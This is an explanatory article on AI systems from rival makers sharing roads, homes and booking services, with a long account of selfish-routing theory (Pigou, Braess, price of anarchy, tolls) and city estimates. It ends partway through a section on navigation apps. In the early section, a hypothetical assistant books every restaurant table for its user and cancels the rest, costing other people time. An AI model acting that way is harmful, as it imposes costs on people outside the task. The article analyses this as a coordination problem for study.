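# AI systems from different developers in shared environments: roads, homes and other common spaces

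## When machines from different makers share a space

AI systems from different companies increasingly act in the same places, each on behalf of its own user or owner. Driverless taxis share streets, thermostats and heaters share rooms, and software assistants compete for the same appointments. These systems affect one another even when their makers didn't plan for it.

Two driverless taxis run by different companies can meet head-on in a street where parked cars leave room for only one vehicle. One has to back up, but each company wrote its own rules for this situation without seeing the other's. Neither car gets through if both wait, and if both reverse, they may both drive in again. The World Journal news story *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") describes a standoff like this in Austin, Texas, among cars from Waymo (a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet), Zoox (owned by Amazon)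 and Tesla.

Such a street is a shared environment, meaning a space or resource that several independently built systems use, so that each one's actions change conditions for the others. It may not be a physical place. For example, the free tables in a town's restaurants are a shared environment for the apps that book them. A system's operator is the company or person that runs it and whose goals it serves. The operator may differ from the maker, as when a householder operates a thermostat that somebody else built. In some cities, a single taxi ride involves three firms. Waymo supplies the driving software, Jaguar makes the car and Uber provides the passengers, according to Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge*.

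### Effects and messages

These systems often affect each other without communicating. In *Are robotaxis finally here?*, a radio report for the US network NPR, Domonoske describes how a Waymo she ordered in Los Angeles stopped in the middle of an intersection where construction workers were trying to get a large truck through. One worker shouted and waved at it without result, and it took about four minutes to get out of the way. The car delayed the truck without any common language, but getting it to move required one.

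A message is something a sender produces to inform a receiver, such as a radio signal, a line of text or a flashing indicator. An effect through the environment reaches everyone nearby, whether or not anyone meant to inform them. The two overlap because software can draw conclusions from what its sensors pick up. When an oncoming car edges forward, it takes up room and also gives the other car's software evidence about what the oncoming car will do next.

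Tesla has published clips of its taxis reacting to rivals' cars. Infobae's *En video* (2026) describes one in which a Tesla stops in its lane while a Waymo making a wide right turn swings partly into its path. In another, filmed at night, a Tesla brakes for a car from Avride, a smaller robotaxi company, that merges too close. The clips are good evidence that rival cars already get in each other's way, but Tesla chose them to promote its own safety record, so they are not a reliable guide to how often this happens or who was at fault.

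### A small example with dinner tables

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, each have such an assistant. If both assistants book one table, arranging dinner takes each person 10 minutes. An assistant that grabs all the tables it can saves its own user 2 minutes and costs the other user 5, because the other now has to hunt for a free place. (The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.)

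| What the assistants do | Anna's minutes | Ben's minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both book one table | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only Anna's grabs tables | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Only Ben's grabs tables | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Both grab tables | 13 | 13 | 26 |

The 5 minutes are an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to others that a party causes but does not take into account. Anna's assistant works for Anna, so it does not consider Ben's lost time.

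A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If Ben's assistant books one table, Anna does better when hers grabs (8 minutes rather than 10). If Ben's grabs, she still does better when hers does too (13 rather than 15). The same holds for Ben, so the bottom row is the only Nash equilibrium, and the assistants can reach it without either malfunctioning. The top row is the social optimum, the pattern with the lowest total time for everyone. The total is 26 minutes at the equilibrium and 20 at the optimum. Economists call the ratio of the two, here 1.3, the price of anarchy.

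Waymo's cars drove about 44 per cent of their miles in September 2025 without a passenger, Planning Magazine reports from data that the company filed with California's utilities regulator. On most of those miles, the cars were travelling to the next pickup or waiting for a call. Empty cars take up road that other drivers could use, so some planners think cities may have to charge operators for it. But taxis with human drivers also run empty between fares, so the figure does not measure extra traffic. Eric Iwersen, the transport director of Tempe, Arizona, told the magazine that robotaxis had not changed congestion there. Little effect would be expected at present numbers, since greater Phoenix, which includes Tempe, has a little over 700 Waymo cars on 315 square miles, or about two per square mile.

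### Miscoordination and conflict

Anna and Ben have partly opposed interests. Other systems get in each other's way even though their goals match. Hammond and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they expect to develop differently.

Miscoordination, in their usage, is a failure to cooperate by systems that have exactly the same goal. Two runners who both want the gold medal do not share a goal, since each prefers a different winner. Two members of a relay team nearly do, since they win or lose together. People's goals rarely match exactly, but a company can give two machines the same goal. Two self-driving cars on the same road also nearly share a goal, even if rivals run them, because a collision would harm both far more than pushing ahead could benefit either.

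When AI systems with the same goal fail to coordinate, the reason is usually that several ways of acting would work equally well, provided that all the systems follow the same one. Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, but a car that perfectly follows the wrong country's convention endangers everyone. Hammond and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation, with language models that had learned American and Indian rules for making way for emergency vehicles. If the systems can communicate, one can in principle simply announce its move and the others can adjust. Since all have the same goal, none gains by lying or deviating. Problems remain when there is no time to communicate, or when two systems attach different actions to the same words.

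Conflict is a wasteful outcome among systems whose goals differ in part. An outcome is wasteful if some other outcome would leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The bottom row of the table is an example, since Anna and Ben would each save 3 minutes by moving to the top row. This definition is broader than the everyday one because it covers an overfished lake where nobody attacked anyone, as well as wars and lawsuits. It is also narrower in one respect. When only Anna's assistant grabs tables, the total is 23 minutes instead of 20 and Ben has good reason to complain, but the outcome does not count as conflict because every change that helps Ben makes Anna worse off.

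The two taxis in the narrow street can fail in either way. If both companies care only about clearing the street, but both cars wait because each is programmed to expect the other to reverse, the failure is miscoordination. If each company has programmed its car never to reverse first, to save its own passengers' time, the same deadlock is a conflict. A bystander could not tell which it was, but an engineer would need to, because a rule such as "the car nearer to a gap backs up" would fix the miscoordination at once. In the conflict, the companies would haggle over the rule, and each would be tempted to build a car that ignores it whenever the other car is likely to give way.

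Hammond and colleagues argue that progress in AI should reduce miscoordination, because more capable systems communicate better and predict each other better, so they see miscoordination mainly as a near-term risk. Conflict may get worse, since it comes from differences in goals, and a more capable system pursues its goal more effectively. In the restaurant example, a person with a telephone could always have booked every table in town, but the tedium of making the calls prevented it. An assistant that can make the bookings in minutes removes that obstacle but not the incentive. Making the assistant more faithful to its user does not help, because the conflict is between the users' interests.

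The reasoning is persuasive, but the conclusion remains uncertain. Hammond and colleagues point out that capable systems could also search for compromises, monitor agreements and mediate disputes. They cite GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of language models manage a fishery, a pasture or industrial pollution together. It covered 15 models, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapse in only 54 per cent of cases. Capable models can therefore fail at this, but the claim about conflict depends on whether they fail more than weaker ones, which is a separate question. Models from 2024 are also a poor guide to those of 2026.

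### One company's team, and everyone else

Groups of machines already work together in automated warehouses, which Hammond and colleagues give as an example of a highly controlled setting that avoids the most severe risks. One company runs all the robots in a warehouse, so it can give them a single goal, plan their routes on one computer, test them together and update them all on the same night. If two robots block an aisle, engineers at a single firm can change how either one behaves.

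Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position Paper* that the standard methods for coordinating machines assume somebody can set each system's objective, the rules of interaction and a coordination algorithm for every participant in advance. Nobody has that role on a public street, and Li and colleagues call the approach impractical where makers design and deploy their systems independently. Hammond and colleagues add that a remedy is unlikely to work among self-interested private developers if it requires every system to learn by the same method or accept altered objectives. Developers also test their systems in isolation, so the first real test of how those systems work together may take place in public.

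What Li and colleagues want instead is systems that adjust their goals as they go, beginning from simple protocols. One of their protocols discourages hoarding by subtracting a penalty from a system's original objective:

J′ = J − αH

Here J is the original objective, H measures how much the system hoards, and α sets the size of the penalty. In the dinner table example, a penalty worth 3 lost minutes would be enough to stop the hoarding. If the other assistant holds back, grabbing extra tables would count as 11 minutes, compared with 10 for booking one. If the other assistant grabs tables too, the figures would be 16 and 15. Each assistant would therefore book one table, and the social optimum would become the equilibrium.

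Li and colleagues expect systems to learn and revise such protocols through feedback from their peers, but getting started is difficult. Suppose that both assistants grab tables and only the maker of Anna's adopts the penalty. Anna's dinner now takes 15 minutes to arrange instead of 13, while Ben's takes 8, so Anna has good reason to switch to Ben's brand. The penalty works only if all makers adopt it together, and the original problem was that no one could bring that about.

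### Why such meetings are becoming common

Hammond and colleagues give three reasons to expect these settings to become more common. Technical progress and publicity keep bringing in new adopters. Systems that act on their own and adapt in use have a competitive advantage over systems that do not adapt or that keep a human in the loop. And systems meet more often as operators deploy them more widely. This is partly because the number of possible pairs between two fleets is the product of their sizes, so doubling both fleets quadruples the pairs, and partly because several makers sell systems for use on the same streets and in the same homes.

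The clearest counts are for robotaxis in the United States. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and from a couple of markets to 15. Its competitors started later, and some are growing fast. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) cites a state tracker on which Tesla's registered autonomous vehicles in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November, while Waymo added 771 in six months. Registered cars are not necessarily in service, so the jump overstates what a resident would notice. The growth has not been smooth either. Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026) reports that California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's taxis from the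 state's freeways in November 2026. Waymo then paused its freeway driving everywhere.

How often vehicles from rival operators meet depends more on how much their service areas overlap than on fleet size. In late 2026, at least six US areas had two or more operators running or approved to start. Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) covers the newest entrants in the last row of the table.

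| Area | Operators | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | Waymo and Tesla carry passengers; Avride tests with a safety driver | Texas Public Radio; Infobae |
| San Antonio | Waymo; Tesla since 9 November 2026 | Texas Public Radio |
| Dallas | Waymo; Avride, through Uber; Tesla announced unsupervised Cybercabs for November 2026 | Infobae; Infobae |
| San Francisco | Waymo and Zoox | Los Angeles Times |
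| Los Angeles County | Waymo; Zoox in Santa Monica, so far for employees, their friends and families | Los Angeles Times |
| Clark County (Las Vegas) | Zoox; Tesla, Waymo and Aviari Services have conditional approval | Los Angeles Times; Nevada Department of Business & Industry |

Under the Nevada approvals, Tesla may run up to 5,000 driverless cars in Clark County within twelve months of receiving its permit, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each. The companies must pass inspections and meet other conditions before they carry passengers. If all three filled their quotas and their cars mixed at random, about 45 per cent of encounters between two of those cars would involve different companies. Boston Consulting Group researchers cited by Planning Magazine forecast about 350,000 robotaxis in the United States by 2035. A consultancy's forecast for nine years ahead is not a reliable number,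 but the predicted growth is hard to dispute.

For homes and power grids, the case rests more on argument than on counts. Li and colleagues foresee robotic assistants working for different users in one house, and energy management systems owned by utilities and householders jointly running the grid. Simpler combinations already exist. A thermostat from one company and a motorised window from another both change the temperature of the same room, and a family that buys them separately has a system that probably nobody has tested as a whole.

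## The cost of everyone taking the fastest road, 1920 to 2003

Economists and engineers worked out how much independent route choices slow traffic long before machines made any of those choices. Their model assumes only that every vehicle takes the quickest route available, so it applies equally to a commuter who knows the local streets, a navigation app and a driverless taxi.

### Pigou's two roads

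The British economist Arthur Pigou imagined the simplest example in 1920, and *The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014) gives its modern form. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road takes 1 hour however many people use it. The narrow road is more direct but gets congested. If a share x of the drivers use it, the trip takes x hours, so it takes 6 minutes with a tenth of the drivers and an hour with all of them.

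The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and it is faster whenever anyone takes the wide one. Every driver therefore takes the narrow road, x rises to 1, and every trip takes 1 hour. This is a Nash equilibrium because no driver can get a shorter trip by switching roads.

A planner who could assign the routes would do better. A share 1 − x of the drivers spends 1 hour on the wide road, and a share x spends x hours on the narrow one, so the average trip takes

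(1 − x) · 1 + x · x = 1 − x + x²

hours. This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half of the drivers then take an hour, as before, and the other half take 30 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

The even split makes half the drivers better off and nobody worse off, so the equilibrium is a conflict in the sense of the previous section. But the even split does not last, because drivers on the wide road can see that the narrow one takes half as long, and they will keep moving over until it is no faster.

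### Wardrop's two principles

In 1952 the traffic theorist J. G. Wardrop defined both patterns in general terms. His first principle applies when each driver acts in their own interest. All the routes that drivers use between any two places then take the same time, and no unused route is quicker. Traffic engineers call this pattern the user equilibrium. His second principle describes the social optimum, and *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) quotes it in full: "The average journey time is a minimum."

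Nothing pushes traffic towards the optimum, because drivers do not bear the delays they cause other people. Correa and colleagues find this explanation in Pigou, in Jules Dupuit as early as 1849 and in Frank Knight in 1924. They expect real city traffic to lie closer to the user equilibrium than to the optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, add that the equilibrium describes a steady state, which rush-hour commuters are perhaps the most likely to reach. Commuters make the same trip often enough to learn which route is quickest. The model fits less well on the day of a football match or a burst water main.

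### Braess's paradox

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make everyone's trip longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, and each can choose to go through town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and the road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B reverses the order, taking 45 minutes from Start to B and T/100 minutes from B to End. The drivers divide evenly, 2,000 to each route, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

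Now the government opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try it goes down the narrow road to A, crosses to B and takes the other narrow road to End. That trip takes about 40 minutes instead of 65, and others soon follow.

Other drivers keep following even as the narrow roads fill up. With all 4,000 drivers on it, the narrow road to A takes 40 minutes, which is still faster than the 45-minute wide road to B. For the same reason, the narrow road out of B is always faster than the wide road out of A. Every driver therefore takes both narrow roads and the link, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 minutes longer than before the link opened. No driver can recover that time alone, because going back to either of the old routes would take 85 minutes.

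The link could still shorten the average trip slightly if a planner assigned the routes. The best plan would send 500 drivers across it and 1,750 along each of the old routes. The narrow roads would then take 22.5 minutes each, so the 500 would need 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5. The average would be 64.7 minutes, a little less than before the link opened. The link therefore makes the best possible average slightly better but the actual average much worse, which raises the price of anarchy from 1 to about 1.24. In the version that Roughgarden and Tardos use, a planner would not use the link at all. Opening it lengthens trips from 3/2 to 2 units of time, which again gives a ratio of 4/3.

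Closing a road seems to have eased traffic in a few cities. After Stuttgart invested in its road network in 1969, traffic improved only when the city closed a section of newly built road. Congestion around 42nd Street in Manhattan eased when New York shut the street for Earth Day in 1990. Neither case is strong evidence of the effect Braess described, because his argument assumes a fixed number of trips, and people who hear that a street will be closed may travel at another time or stay at home.

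### Why drivers settle down at all

Both examples assumed that traffic reaches an equilibrium. But when one driver changes roads, travel times change for other drivers, who may then switch too, and this might go on forever. The economist Robert Rosenthal ruled this out in 1973 for what are now called congestion games. *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) describes these as situations in which each party's payoff depends on the resources it picks and on how crowded they are.

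*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) uses a version of Pigou's network with ten drivers. Crossing a narrow bridge takes as many minutes as there are cars on it, and a wide freeway always takes 10 minutes.

For each road, list the time it takes with one car, with two cars, and so on up to the number of cars now on it, and add up the list. The sum of these figures over all roads is the potential:

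Φ = Σ [t(1) + t(2) + … + t(n)]

Here n is the number of cars on a road and t(n) is the travel time on that road with n cars. When a driver leaves a road, its list loses the last entry, t(n), which is the time the driver was spending there. When the driver joins another road, that road's list gains the time the driver will spend on it. The potential therefore changes by the same amount as the driver's travel time.

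| Cars on the bridge | Total minutes, all ten cars | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 65 |
| 6 | 76 | 61 |
| 7 | 79 | 58 |
| 8 | 84 | 56 |
| 9 | 91 | 55 |
| 10 | 100 | 55 |

The first driver to move from the freeway to the bridge cuts her trip from 10 minutes to 6, which lowers the potential by 4. She also delays each of the five cars already on the bridge by a minute, so total travel time rises by 1 minute. Every switch that saves the driver time also lowers the potential. Ten cars can be split between two roads in only a limited number of ways, so the switching must end, and it ends only when no driver can save time by moving.

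The tenth car gains nothing by taking the bridge, so the last two rows are both equilibria. The price of anarchy is based on the worse one, so it is 100/75 = 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos use a model in which each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. All equilibria in that model have the same total travel time, so it doesn't matter which one is used.

In Rosenthal's proof, only one driver changes roads at a time. If ten drivers face two identical narrow roads and all start on the same one, they may all switch to the empty road the next day, find it full and switch back. The proof doesn't rule this out, and it seems more plausible when navigation apps show many people the same information.

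The potential also gives a first limit on the damage, because it shows that selfish route choice can at most double the total travel time under two assumptions. Each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, and every road's travel time is ax + b, where x is the traffic on that road and neither a nor b is negative. The potential of any traffic pattern then lies between half its total travel time and the whole of it, and the equilibrium has the lowest potential. The equilibrium's total time is therefore at most twice its own potential, which is at most twice the optimum's potential, which is at most twice the optimum's total time.

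### How large the loss can be

The true limit for straight-line delays is lower. In 1999 Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou studied users who share a few parallel links, and proposed measuring the lack of coordination by the ratio of the worst equilibrium to the optimum. Papadimitriou soon named this ratio the price of anarchy. Roughgarden and Tardos studied road networks of any size and shape, with any number of starting points and destinations. They proved that if every delay has the form ax + b, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum, which Correa and colleagues call a welcome surprise. Pigou's two-road example already reaches this limit, so the ratio can't be higher in a whole city with delays of that form.

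Real roads do not behave that way. Traffic hardly slows a half-empty road, but it slows a nearly full one severely. To see what this does, let the narrow road in Pigou's network take x^p hours instead of x, with p above 1. At equilibrium everyone still takes the narrow road and still needs 1 hour. The average trip takes 1 − x + x^(p+1) hours, which is lowest when (p + 1)x^p = 1. Putting that value of x back into the average and dividing 1 by the result gives the price of anarchy:

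1 / (1 − p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p))

| Power p | Share on the narrow road at the optimum | Average trip at the optimum, hours | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 3.51 |

As p grows, the planner needs to send fewer drivers the long way round, and the rest travel faster. With p = 4, keeping a third of the traffic off the narrow road cuts the average travel time by more than half. Selfish drivers don't get this benefit, because they keep joining the narrow road until it is no faster than the long way round.

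In *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, Roughgarden (2002) proved that the last column holds for every network whose delays are polynomials of degree p or less with no negative coefficients. The case p = 4 matters most in practice because the standard formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads multiplies the travel time on an empty road by 1 + 0.15(x/m)⁴, where m is the road's capacity. In the worst case under this formula, selfish routing slightly more than doubles the total travel time.

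No limit covers all roads, since the ratio keeps growing with p. The ratio also grows without limit where delay rises towards infinity as traffic approaches capacity, as it does in a queue. For that case, Roughgarden gives the worst ratio as ½(1 + √(u/(u − R))), where u is the smallest capacity of any road and R is the largest total amount of traffic. The worst ratio is about 2.1 if R is 90 per cent of u, and 5.5 if R is 99 per cent of u.

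Roughgarden and Tardos found that, however steeply delays rise, the total travel time at equilibrium is never more than the time a planner would need to move twice as much traffic over the same roads. In Pigou's original network, the equilibrium total is 1, and the best a planner can do with double the traffic is 1.75.

The results also apply to some physical systems that similar mathematics describes. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device in which a weight hangs from two springs joined by a short, taut string, with two longer strings hanging slack beside them. Cutting the taut string makes the weight rise, just as closing Braess's link shortens every trip. Their bound implies that no such cut can reduce the weight's distance from the support by more than a quarter.

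### Why two roads are the worst case

A network with two roads can be as bad as one with thousands, where streams of traffic from different places cross and block each other. This seems odd, but a short argument shows why it is true when delay rises in a straight line with traffic.

Take any network at equilibrium. Let f be the traffic on one of its roads and t(f) the travel time there, and suppose a planner wants the road to carry g instead. Imagine an extra road beside it that always takes t(f), and send the drivers who leave along that one. The two together form a Pigou network. The drivers who leave save nothing, and the g drivers who stay save t(f) − t(g) each, so the total saving is

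g · (t(f) − t(g)) = a · g · (f − g)

This saving is largest when half of the traffic leaves, when it equals af²/4. The drivers on this road spent a total of af² + bf at equilibrium, so the planner has saved at most a quarter of their time. If the same holds on every road, the optimal total travel time can't be less than 3/4 of the equilibrium total, and the ratio of equilibrium to optimal time can't exceed 4/3.

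Including the imaginary roads does not make the calculation understate the possible savings. At equilibrium, every driver is already on the quickest route at current travel times, so if those times stayed fixed, no rearrangement could reduce total travel time. All of the planner's gain must therefore come from roads that speed up as they empty, and the calculation has counted that gain in full.

The same argument works for steeper delays, with a larger share in place of a quarter. Roughgarden concludes that no restriction on the layout of the roads improves the worst case. The harm from selfish routing comes from how sharply delay rises with traffic. However, this conclusion assumes that each driver is a negligible share of the traffic. If users each control a sizeable share, as a company that routes many cars does, complicated networks can be worse than any set of parallel roads.

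### The toll that restores the optimum

The same comparison shows what would have to change for selfish drivers to choose the optimum. If x drivers use a road and each needs t(x), together they spend x · t(x). Additional traffic raises this total at the rate

t(x) + x · t′(x)

where t′(x) is the rate at which the travel time rises with traffic. The part t(x) is the newcomer's own trip, which the newcomer already takes into account. The part x · t′(x) is the delay to everybody else on the road. It is the externality, and a toll of that size makes the newcomer count it.

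On Pigou's wide road, more traffic delays nobody, so the toll is zero. On the narrow road, t′(x) = 1, and at the even split x = 1/2, so the toll is worth half an hour. A driver there spends half an hour on the road and pays a toll worth another half hour, for a total equivalent to one hour, the same as on the wide road. Nobody gains by switching, so the even split is now an equilibrium, which it was not without the toll.

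This works on any network where the total time on each road, x · t(x), curves upwards. Roughgarden and Tardos credit economists of the 1950s with noticing that the optimum is the user equilibrium that would arise if drivers minimised t(x) + x · t′(x) instead of t(x). The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) therefore treats finding the optimum and finding the equilibrium as mathematically equivalent problems, although only the optimum requires central control.

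Whether drivers benefit from a toll depends on what happens to the revenue. In Pigou's network, every driver bears a cost of 1 with or without the toll, so the whole gain is in the revenue. In the example with 4,000 drivers and a free link, the toll would leave drivers worse off. The toll on each narrow road would be worth 22.5 minutes. A driver who crosses the link would spend 45 minutes and pay 45 more, and a driver on an old route would spend 67.5 minutes and pay 22.5. Both costs total 90, compared with 80 before the toll. The average cost falls to the optimal 64.7 only if the authority returns the revenue to drivers, about 25 minutes' worth each. Youn and colleagues raise the same objection for roads that follow the Bureau of Public Roads formula.

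The authority also has to know how traffic affects travel time on every road and how to convert that time into money. People differ in what a minute is worth to them, so a toll that is right on average will be too high for some drivers and too low for others.

### How close real cities come to the worst case

The bounds describe the worst possible network carrying the worst possible amount of traffic, and the amount matters a great deal. Suppose Pigou's network carries r units of traffic instead of 1, and the narrow road takes as many hours as it has units on it. If r is 1/2 or less, the planner also wants everyone on the narrow road, so the ratio is 1. The ratio peaks at 4/3 when r = 1, then falls to 1.14 at r = 2 and 1.03 at r = 10, because a growing share of traffic takes the wide road whether drivers or the planner choose the routes. At r = 10, nearly everyone is on it in both cases.

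Youn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in several families of artificial networks, and *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021), a review, reports numerical evidence that the ratio shrinks as a power of demand once demand is large. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) also reports that the worst cases typically need delicately tuned traffic and delays, but it constructs an exception, a simple set of parallel roads on which the ratio stays above 1 at every level of traffic.

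Estimates for real places differ in what they measure as much as in their results. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) used recorded speeds in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Monnot and colleagues used recorded trips, and Youn and colleagues used street maps.

| Area | Ratio | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and Cambridge | Up to 1.30 | Simulated trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common on 246 road links | Youn and colleagues |
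| London | Up to 1.24 | Simulated trips from Borough to Farringdon on 217 links | Youn and colleagues |
| New York | Up to 1.28 | Simulated trips from Washington Market Park to the Queens Midtown Tunnel on 319 links | Youn and colleagues |
| Eastern Massachusetts | About 1.5 on average | Highways in the evening peak, April 2012 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Singapore | At most 1.34 | Morning trips of 15,875 students, by car and public transport | Monnot and colleagues |

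Youn and colleagues took the lengths and lanes of the main roads from Google Maps, and assumed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour everywhere and a delay that rises with the tenth power of traffic. They calculated the user equilibrium and the optimum for different amounts of traffic. The figure for Boston, which occurs at 10,000 vehicles an hour, is the highest they found, but it is far below the 3.5 that is possible with a tenth power. It means that trips take 30 per cent longer than they need to, so the optimum would save 23 per cent of the time people now spend, not the 30 per cent that Youn and colleagues describe as wasted.

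The simulation sends all of its cars from one place to one other place, with no other traffic on the streets. The ratios therefore show what the street plans make possible and do not measure rush hour in any of the three cities. In an example of Braess's paradox, closing any one of six links in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York would have shortened the simulated trips. Youn and colleagues acknowledge that the list of links would be different for other starting points and destinations.

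Zhang and colleagues had the average speed on more than 13,000 stretches of road for every minute of 2012. They converted speeds into traffic volumes and estimated how many people were travelling between each pair of places. They then inferred the delay formula that would make the observed traffic a user equilibrium, and used it with the trip estimates to compute the lowest possible total travel time. The observed total averaged about 1.5 times that optimum on each of three overlapping networks, the smallest with 24 links and the largest with 258, so perfect coordination would save about a third of the time.

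The three averages agree, which is reassuring, but the daily figures are less consistent. On the middle network, some days were close to 1 and others above 2.2, with no obvious relation to the same days' figures for the larger network, which contains the middle one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the additional roads change the possible routes too much for the figures to match. Errors in the estimates could produce the same scatter, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their conversion from speed to volume has limited accuracy. The method also assumes that drivers were at equilibrium, so it cannot test whether they were.

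The Singapore data do allow such a test. Students there carried sensors that recorded their position every 13 seconds for up to four days. Monnot and colleagues compared students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left within 20 minutes of each other and went to the same school by the same type of transport. At a user equilibrium, their trips should take about the same time. Excluding the fastest student in each group, the median gap to the fastest was 4 minutes 40 seconds, on trips that averaged around 29 minutes. About 94 per cent of the students who used the same type of transport every day also kept to the same route, so most had evidently settled into a routine, though many were not taking the quickest route.

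To estimate the loss, Monnot and colleagues divided the recorded travel times by the times Google gave for the same trips in light traffic. No planner can make a trip faster than it would be on an empty road, so the result, 1.34, is an upper limit on the price of anarchy. It is well below the 2.15 possible under the Bureau of Public Roads formula. They calculate that the difference would amount to about 730,000 hours a day if all of Singapore's workers and students were commuting.

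That comparison makes the roads look better than they were, because more than half of the students took buses or trains. The ratio was 1.18 for public transport alone and 1.86 for cars. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), an earlier version of the study, gave a narrower range of 1.11 to 1.22 overall and 1.40 to 1.94 for cars. Its lower figures came from dividing by Google's times in heavy traffic. Those are the best times for one driver while everyone else travels as usual, not the times at the optimum, so the lower figures are not a lower bound on the price of anarchy.

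The ceiling of 1.86 for cars does not establish how much a planner could save, because the gap between a rush-hour trip and an empty road comes partly from poor route choice and partly from the number of cars, which no choice of routes can reduce. Monnot and colleagues stress that a completely jammed city can have a price of anarchy close to 1, since a planner could do little better with that many cars. Such a city would gain almost nothing from better coordination between vehicles and would need fewer car trips or more road space.

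## Navigation apps and traffic jams, 1991 to 2026

Many of the Singapore students took longer to get to school than neighbours making the same trip, and a navigation app could have shown them the quicker route. Around 1990, engineers hoped that such tools would relieve congestion for everybody. In *Framework and Models for the Provision of Real-Time Driver Information*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kaysi (1991) argued that live information could reduce both everyday congestion and the jams that follow accidents.

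Two papers published in a transport journal in September 1991 had more cautious conclusions. De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) modelled a morning rush hour in which commuters choose when to leave and which of two routes to take, while the capacity of each route varies at random. In the model, telling every driver the exact capacities lowers the expected cost of travel, but less accurate information may not, partly because drivers also change their departure times. For example, if drivers are wrongly told that a bridge is clear, those who would have left early to be safe may wait another quarter of an hour and all reach the bridge together.

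In the other paper, *System performance and user response under real-time information* (1991), Hani Mahmassani and R. Jayakrishnan simulated commuters who could change route at any junction, and varied the share of cars with a navigation device. According to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps*, Mahmassani warned that year of "possible misconceptions" that information automatically improves traffic. Most of the early studies, according to the same article, found large benefits for informed drivers as long as there were few of them.

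### From habit to the user equilibrium

*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) uses a two-road example to show why the first app users help. The short road is 875 metres long and has one lane, while the long road is 1,350 metres long and has two. Without an app, 33 per cent of drivers take the short road, because people who know nothing about the traffic tend to prefer the bigger one. If q cars an hour use a road, the trip takes 1.05 + q/150 minutes on the short road and 1.62 + q/150 minutes on the long one.

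The table assumes 1,500 cars an hour and app users who always take the quicker road. Regret is the time a driver could have saved by taking the quickest route at current travel times. Monnot and colleagues measured it among the Singapore students.

| Drivers with the app | Cars an hour, short road | Cars an hour, long road | Minutes, short road | Minutes, long road | Average trip | Average regret |
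|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 1,005 | 4.35 | 8.32 | 7.01 | 2.66 |
| 10% | 595 | 905 | 5.02 | 7.65 | 6.61 | 1.59 |
| 20% | 696 | 804 | 5.69 | 6.98 | 6.38 | 0.69 |
| 30% or more | 793 | 707 | 6.34 | 6.34 | 6.34 | 0 |

The first app users leave the long road and save more than three minutes each. Drivers who stay on the long road also save time, because it becomes less crowded. Only drivers who were already on the short road lose time. Once about 30 per cent of drivers have the app, both roads take the same time, which is the user equilibrium, and more app users do not change travel times.

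The average trip is shortest when 27.5 per cent of drivers have the app. A larger share lengthens it by about a quarter of a second on these roads. The increase is far greater on Pigou's two roads from the previous section. If only a tenth of drivers know about the narrow road, the average trip takes 54.6 minutes. As apps show the road to more people, the average falls to 45 minutes when half of all drivers use it, then climbs to 60 when all of them do.

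In both examples, apps push traffic towards the user equilibrium. Whether that shortens trips depends on how poor drivers' old habits were and how far the equilibrium is from the optimum. Toso and colleagues cite a similar model by Théophile Cabannes, in which wider use of apps can increase total travel time and send more cars onto secondary roads. They also cite an informational version of Braess's paradox, in which telling drivers about more routes increases total travel time, and the increase is greatest when every driver knows every route.

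### When drivers queue for the faster road

Toso and colleagues studied what happens when a road is full, which the older models of app use ignored. In their model, the short road can take at most 900 cars an hour and the long one 1,800. Cars that cannot get in wait on an access road, which has unlimited room. Total demand is below the combined capacity of 2,700, so a suitable split between the roads would let every car through. Some drivers follow fixed habits, and the rest use an app. As a road's travel time rises, fewer app users choose it.

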